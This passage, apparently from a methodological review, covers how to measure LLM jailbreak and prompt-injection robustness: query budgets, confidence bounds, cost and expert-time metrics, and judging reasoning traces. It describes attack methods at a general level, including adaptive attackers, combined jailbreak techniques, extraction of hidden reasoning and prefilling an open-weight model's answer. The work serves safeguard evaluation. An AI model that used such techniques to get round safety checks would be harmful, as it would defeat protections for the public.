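*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes one explanation, that extra computation helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data. Models that are already fairly robust, for example through adversarial training, would then gain the most from reasoning. The supporting experiments include models that process images as well as text. Anthropic's later results don't fit this hypothesis well, because Opus 5 was far more robust than Opus 4.8 in coding but gained nothing there from reasoning. However, there may have been too few successful attacks to measure a gain. The hypothesis also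 concerns how familiar the attack is to the model, which the system card doesn't report.

The correlation is uncertain. Dziemian and colleagues repeated the comparison on 13 newer models and found a correlation of −0.31 between GPQA scores and attack success, almost the same strength as the institute's. With so few models, the data are consistent with any correlation from about −0.7, which is strongly negative, to about 0.3, which is weakly positive. Ten of the 13 models ran without reasoning, so this result is little evidence of what reasoning contributes.

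The attacks from the 2025 competition have also become outdated. Anthropic stopped using the benchmark built from them because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. Newer Claude models clearly resist those particular attacks, but the scores can't show whether this comes from better reasoning, general capability or training on similar attacks.

### Should the judge see the reasoning?

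Judging a model's reasoning traces instead of its final answers can reverse the conclusion of a test. Wu and colleagues also judged the traces alone, and on this measure robustness fell as reasoning grew longer. For one model derived from DeepSeek R1, it fell from about 90% to below 20% on prompt injection. On harmful requests, the models' robustness fell by 20 to 40 points, although their final answers were about as safe as before.

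Part of this decline comes from how failures are counted. A trace fails if it contains unsafe material anywhere, so adding text can never turn a failure into a pass. If every token also carried at least some fixed risk of being unsafe, the chance of failure would grow with the length of the trace, as the chance of a jailbreak grows with repeated attempts. A risk of 1 in 10,000 per token would give at least about a 1% chance of failure in 100 tokens and 80% in 16,000. A fixed minimum risk is a strong assumption, because a trace may stop discussing the harmful details once the model has begun to refuse. A crude judge could also fail a trace that repeats an attacker's instruction only to explain why the model should ignore it.

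*Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou et al., 2026) compared the reasoning traces and final answers of 15 reasoning models on about 41,000 prompts each. Two language models scored each trace and answer from 1 to 5 on 20 safety principles. The paper calls an unsafe trace followed by a safe answer a *leak*, and a safe-looking trace followed by an unsafe answer an *escape*. A judge therefore needs to see both the trace and the answer to catch both kinds of failure.

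On average, every model's traces scored as more severe than its answers, but the gaps were small. The largest, for Gemini 3.1 Pro, was 0.0278 points, equivalent to about half a point on just one of the 20 principles. Li and colleagues explain that most prompts produced little harm, so the averages don't show the small number of serious cases. Their principles also cover misinformation and bias, so an unsafe trace would not necessarily help somebody carry out a harmful request. Developers of leading closed models usually don't return the raw trace, so the judges may have scored summaries of those models' traces instead.

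A jailbreak test should score the output that the attacker can see. If the interface returns the reasoning trace, or the model is open-weight, a trace with usable instructions is a successful attack even when the final answer is a refusal, so the judge needs to see both. If the trace is hidden, the main success rate should be based on the answer alone. In prompt injection, the attacker usually wants the model to take an action, so unsafe reasoning that leads to no action matters less.

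A reasoning trace still matters when it is hidden. Wu and colleagues cite a competition in which people extracted hidden reasoning from both o1-preview and o1-mini at least ten times, in fewer than 8,000 attempts. Some models also use tools while they reason, so an attack can cause harm before the model writes an answer. In a simulation of this, the share of attacks that one open model resisted fell from 100% to about 87% as its reasoning limit rose from 100 to 8,000 tokens. The model could not call the tools, so this was only a demonstration of the risk.

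Comparing a model's results with reasoning on and off can be misleading if the judge also sees the reasoning trace. The trace adds thousands of tokens in which the judge could find harm or wrongly flag it, so reasoning could appear to make the model less safe even if the answers were identical. Reporting separate success rates for answers and traces avoids this, and only the rate for answers is comparable with that of a model that doesn't reason.

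## How many queries should a credible evaluation use?

The right query budget depends on what the tester wants to claim. One confirmed jailbreak shows that a weakness exists, however few queries it took. Claiming that a model can withstand a certain amount of effort requires a large number of failed attempts.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose a tester makes n independent attempts at one request and none succeeds. If each attempt had a chance p of succeeding, the chance of such a clean run was (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester can reject any value of p that would have made a clean run very unlikely, by convention less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives the largest value that survives:

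p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If none of n attempts produces a jailbreak, the 95% upper bound on p, the probability that an attempt succeeds, is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 100 attempts without a jailbreak, the upper bound is about 3%.

Finding no jailbreak in n attempts is a weak guarantee against a persistent attacker. If the success rate per attempt is at the 95% upper confidence bound (about 3% for n = 100), another n attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one jailbreak.

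To keep the risk over an attacker's 1,000 attempts below 5%, p must be no more than about 0.005%, and the bound falls that low only after about 58,000 clean test attempts. However many attempts the attacker will make, testers need about 58 times as many, or fewer if they tolerate more risk.

| Largest acceptable risk over 1,000 attempts | Clean attempts needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4,300 |
| 20% | 13,400 |
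| 10% | 28,400 |
| 5% | 58,400 |
| 1% | 298,000 |

These numbers are per request, so meeting the 5% standard for all 159 requests that Hughes and colleagues used would take about 9.3 million queries. Forecasting methods need far fewer because they assume that the distribution of difficulty across requests has a particular shape, an assumption the 3/n bound doesn't require.

Pooling the requests doesn't solve the problem, because it only bounds the average p. If 100 attempts at each of 200 requests all fail, the tester has 20,000 failed attempts and can bound the average at 0.015%. That bound still allows one request to succeed 3% of the time if the other 199 never do, and an attacker who cares about that one request will probably succeed within a few dozen attempts.

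### Why the bound does not cover adaptive attempts

The rule of three assumes that p is the same on every attempt, but an adaptive search is designed to raise p as it goes. For example, a search might need about 150 queries to find which wordings the target doesn't refuse, and nearly always succeed soon afterwards. A tester who stopped at 100 queries would never see a jailbreak. Concluding that p is at most 3% would be badly wrong, since an attacker with 200 queries would usually succeed.

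A tester can treat each complete, independent run as one attempt, but the bound then covers only runs of the same kind and length. If 100 separate runs of 90 queries all fail, the chance that such a run succeeds is at most about 3%, with 95% confidence. After a single failed run, the bound is 95%, however many queries the run contained. A full PAIR run has 30 independent streams, so if all of them fail, the bound on each stream's chance of success is about 10%.

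### Queries, tokens, money and hours

Equal numbers of queries can involve very different amounts of work, as with GCG and PAIR, and reasoning models make the difference much larger. For a target that charges by the token, one query costs

cost = input price × prompt tokens + output price × (reasoning tokens + answer tokens)

Claude Opus 4.5 launched at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens (Willison, 2025, *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*). At those prices, a 200-token request that gets a 100-token refusal costs about a third of a cent. If the model first writes 5,000 reasoning tokens and the provider bills them as output, the same query costs about 13 cents, or 37 times as much. The 58,000 clean attempts would cost about $200 without reasoning and $7,500 with it.

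The length of the trace also varies with the prompt, so two attacks that use the same number of queries on the same model can require different amounts of computation. Counting tokens accounts for this difference, but not for the extra computation that a larger model uses per token.

Measuring effort in money lets an evaluation add up its use of the target, the attacker model and the judge. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, uses this measure to compare four leading models. The team assembled 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques and tried them on requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one of these domains. To save money, the team first tried each combination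 on eight requests per domain and dropped those that worked on fewer than four.

Random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, at an average cost of $58 each, and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at $278 each. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Timm and colleagues used the rule of three to estimate that an attacker searching the same way would have to spend at least $14,200 to find one for either model. They give the same figure for every combination of model and domain in which they found nothing, so it reflects the limit of the test and can't be used to rank those models.

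The dollar cost of a jailbreak depends on how it is calculated. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of the results, gives a cost of $24 for cyberattacks on Grok 4.5, apparently the money spent divided by the number of jailbreaks found. The technical report also estimates that an attacker would spend $206 to find one reliable jailbreak, after discounting near-duplicates, or $954 if the attacker skipped the cheap first screen. Timm and colleagues found that such choices changed the prices but not the ranking of the models. Prices also change for reasons unrelated to safety. Claude Opus 4.5 launched at a third of the previous Opus price per token, so the same attack on it would have cost a third as much even if its safeguards had been identical.

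Query counts and dollar budgets don't measure the attacker's skill, so the same 100 queries can be a much stronger attack when an expert chooses them. One experienced red-teamer at FAR.AI put together 500 combinations from the same techniques. Of these, 385 (77%, up from 6%) were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, and 231 (46%, up from 2%) were universal jailbreaks for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Expert time accounts for the attacker's skill, and the UK AI Security Institute uses it as its main measure. For two systems released six months apart, the time needed to find a universal jailbreak rose about fortyfold, from ten minutes to over seven hours. The finished attacks worked about equally well on both, so their success rate would not have shown this progress.

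The time needed to jailbreak a model varies with the kind of request, the developer and the release date. The institute generally found requests outside biological misuse much easier to jailbreak, even on the same model. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, puts the time for recent models at around 30 minutes for some developers and five hours for others.

Expert hours are hard to reproduce, though, because experts may differ greatly in speed, and one who has already broken a model starts the next with useful knowledge. In a public contest in November 2026, described in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, an average of more than 1,200 each. Only 1,179 of them, about a quarter, achieved a break. A developer who hired three contestants at random would have had about a 40% chance of seeing no breaks.

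### Results by number of attempts

Few published results show how the attack success rate grows with the number of attempts. Gray Swan's tracker reports its chemical and biological misuse tests as the chance that a single attempt succeeds. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 1.4% for chemical misuse. After 100 independent attempts per request, that rate would rise to 76% if every request were equally hard, but would stay at 1.4% if 1.4% of requests always succeeded and the rest never did. The single-attempt rate can't show where the model falls between these extremes.

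The attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.5, 4.7% at one attempt and 63.0% at 100, are more informative, but news reports disagree about what Gray Swan attacked. VentureBeat reported that the rates came from coding environments, which Anthropic's system card for the model contradicts. The card's coding test gave success rates of 0.3% or 0.7% at one attempt and 10.0% or 17.5% at 200, depending on whether extended thinking was on.

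The system card describes a separate benchmark with results at 1, 10 and 100 attempts. Gray Swan built it from the attacks on AI agents in the 2025 competition, choosing ones that had worked on several models. The attacks were meant to cause harms that included leaking confidential data and taking forbidden actions. One version contained only instructions hidden in outside material. Another added jailbreaks and direct attacks by the user, which raised success rates for all the models. Anthropic's launch chart, as Willison transcribes it, is labelled only "prompt-injection style attacks", which could describe either version. In either case, the 63.0% comes from reusing selected strong attacks, and doesn't measure how often 100 rewordings of an ordinary harmful request would succeed.

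The same chart shows why the number of attempts matters when comparing models. All five ran with reasoning on.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.3% | 41.9% | 72.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.3% | 51.1% | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.6% | 58.2% | 87.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 60.7% | 92.0% |

With one attempt, the attack success rate is a third lower against Haiku than against GPT-5.1. With 100 attempts, the rates are nearly equal, so Haiku's advantage would protect a user mainly from attackers who give up after a few attempts.

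Anthropic's coding and computer-use tests used Shade, an adaptive attacker from Gray Swan that gets up to 200 attempts to refine an attack. In the computer-use tests of Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking, extra safeguards cut the attack success rate at one attempt from 14.2% to 9.1%. At 200 attempts, the rate was 85.7% without the safeguards and 92.9% with them. That increase is probably chance, because the percentages correspond to 12 and 13 scenarios out of 14. The safeguards seem to have slowed the attacker without stopping it, which the single-attempt rates alone would not have shown.

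No attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 with extended thinking in the computer-use test, even after 200 attempts. But the test covered only 14 scenarios, so the 95% upper bound on the share of similar scenarios that Shade could break is 19%. Anthropic said it would develop stronger attacks. For the next model, Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reports attack success rates in computer use of 17.8% at one attempt and 78.6% at 200, again with extended thinking and no safeguards. Either the newer model was weaker or the attacker had improved, and it isn't possible to tell which from these figures.

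### Turning effort into an estimate of risk

Seven hours of expert time may be a serious or a trivial obstacle, depending on who wants to misuse the model and how long they would persist. In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the UK AI Security Institute asks which measurements of safeguards developers should use and what thresholds they should set for a given level of risk. Its researchers and several collaborators propose an answer in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) imagine a developer who must show that an AI assistant adds no more than a set amount of expected harm. The developer is concerned with novices who have less than $30,000 and spend at least two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

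The developer first pays a red team to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests, and records how many each member has obtained after each hour of work. Constantly banning the team for suspicious requests would slow the test, so the developer instead adds the time it would have taken to recover from each ban. A second team estimates this time by trying to get new accounts. The result is a curve, E(r), for the extra time needed to get r requests answered.

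Experts then estimate how the chance of causing harm, p(t), grows with the time t that a novice invests, and how many novices would persist that long, described by a density f(t). With a attempts per year and an average damage D from each success, the annual risk is

R = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The developer calculates R with no assistant and again with the safeguarded assistant. The difference is the risk that the assistant adds. The red team's curve enters by delaying progress. If a novice would send Q requests a day to an assistant without safeguards, r requests take r/Q days, and with safeguards they take r/Q + E(r) days. The chance of success at the later date is the same as it would have been at the earlier one:

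p_with safeguards(r/Q + E(r)) = p_without safeguards(r/Q)

For example, suppose 20 novices a year start a project that needs answers to 100 requests, at five a day. Half of them would persist for the 20 days this takes, and one in ten of those who persist would succeed, so the expected number of successes is one a year. If evading the safeguards adds 40 days, and only a tenth of the novices would persist for 60, that number falls to 0.2. If 0.1 successes a year would have happened without any assistant, the safeguards have cut the added risk from 0.9 successes a year to 0.1.

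The shape of the curve matters more than the time to the first jailbreak. If a novice needed seven hours to find a universal jailbreak and it then worked on every request, the project would take 21 days instead of 20, and the safeguards would prevent almost nothing. The institute expects a novice to need far longer than its experts did, but novices can also copy a published jailbreak. Bans and rapid patching can therefore matter as much as how hard the first jailbreak is to find, because they make the attacker repeat the work.

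Clymer and colleagues have the red team continue after release, watching for jailbreaks that appear online or on black markets. They also simulate a sudden, complete failure of the safeguards. With their example settings, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold, so a developer who fixes the problem or restricts access within one month stays below it. This works only when harmful projects are slow, because a jailbreak that let someone cause great harm in a few days would leave no time to respond.

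The model's inputs are mostly expert judgements, and Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It assumes that an assistant affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes. A red team can use the model to decide where to cap its query budget, because there is little reason to measure E(r) beyond the time anyone would persist.

### A small fixed budget, or one set by the threat

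A tester can use the same reasoning to set the query budget for an automated test. Suppose a provider bans an account after 50 suspicious queries, a new account takes two days to get, and the most persistent attacker would give up after 90 days. That attacker could use 45 accounts and send 2,250 queries. To show that the attacker would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding on one harmful request, even after spending all 2,250 queries on it, the tester would need about 131,000 independent attempts with no successful jailbreak.

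The tester could use the same number of queries for 59 complete adaptive runs of 2,250 queries each. If all 59 failed, the 95% upper bound on the chance that such a run succeeds would also be about 5%. This second design is a better use of the queries because it includes whatever the attacker can learn within a run. The result still depends on the quality of the search method, and the query total covers only one request.

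Most evaluators don't have the budget to do this for a long list of requests. A small fixed test uses few enough queries to repeat on every release, and because the attacks stay the same, a change in the result is more likely to come from the model. Timm and colleagues ran the same combinations on two versions of Grok and showed that the biological jailbreaks found by their expert no longer worked on the newer version, but that it was no better in the other four domains. Their random search also found the same weak spots as the expert. Across the ten pairs of model and domain for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two sets of success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93.

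Small tests become uninformative for the most robust models. Timm and colleagues excluded adaptive searches because of their cost, but acknowledged that fixed attacks tend to stop making progress on those models. None of their 1,500 combinations succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, but AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that a universal jailbreak has since gotten the model to help with cyberattacks.

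A small fixed query budget is therefore enough to fail a model, compare versions, or decide where to look harder, but not to support a claim that a model with dangerous capabilities is safe to release. For that claim, the budget should match the number of queries a realistic attacker could make. An evaluator who can't run that many for every request should test fewer requests thoroughly and limit the claim to those.

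### What a report should state

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers start by stating what their safeguards must prevent, which attackers they are considering, and what they assume about those attackers. Without this information, a reader can't judge whether 100 attempts were ample or too few.

Evaluators should report the success rate at every number of attempts up to the budget. From a single point, readers can miss that one model's advantage over another disappears or reverses with more attempts, as in the comparison of Haiku 4.5 with GPT-5.1. Evaluators should also report the resampling baseline over the same numbers of attempts. Timm and colleagues sent each unaltered request ten times, which at least catches requests that a model will answer if asked repeatedly. For a reasoning model, evaluators should also give the reasoning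 setting, the output limit and the tokens actually used. In FAR.AI's test, the output limit ranged from 8,192 to 128,000 tokens, and the two most robust models went through the first screen at medium reasoning while the others ran at higher settings.

The stopping rule affects how to interpret even a clean result. Suppose a developer tests a model, finds a jailbreak, applies a patch and tests again, repeating this until 100 attempts in a row fail. If the patches do nothing and p stays at 3%, each round has about a 5% chance of coming out clean by luck, and the chance of getting a clean round within 20 rounds is about 60%. The 3/n bound is valid only if the report also counts the earlier rounds.

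A report also needs the judge's error rates. FAR.AI's automated judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of failed attempts and missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks in a sample of 600 responses labelled by people. If a judge misses real jailbreaks at that rate at random, the bound after n clean attempts rises from 3/n to 3.9/n. A universal jailbreak would also have to work on about 98% of requests for the judge to count it as working on 75%.

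The judge's miss rate is least certain for robust models, where it matters most. The labelled sample included 200 responses from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which rarely failed, and people found no real jailbreaks among them after a second review, so the sample can't be used to estimate how many jailbreaks the judge would miss on robust models. It also contained no responses from Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

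Readers also need to know how useful the harmful answers were. Timm and colleagues checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct. Anthropic notes that developers and governments have no agreed framework for describing how severe a jailbreak is, so for now evaluators have to describe what the attacker obtained.

Finally, the report must state what access the tester had, because this can greatly change the result. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, found that this open-weight model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests. When they wrote the opening of the model's answer themselves, which anyone running the model can do, it complied with up to 99.4%. Sending more direct requests would have made the 0.3% estimate more precise but would not have revealed this weakness.
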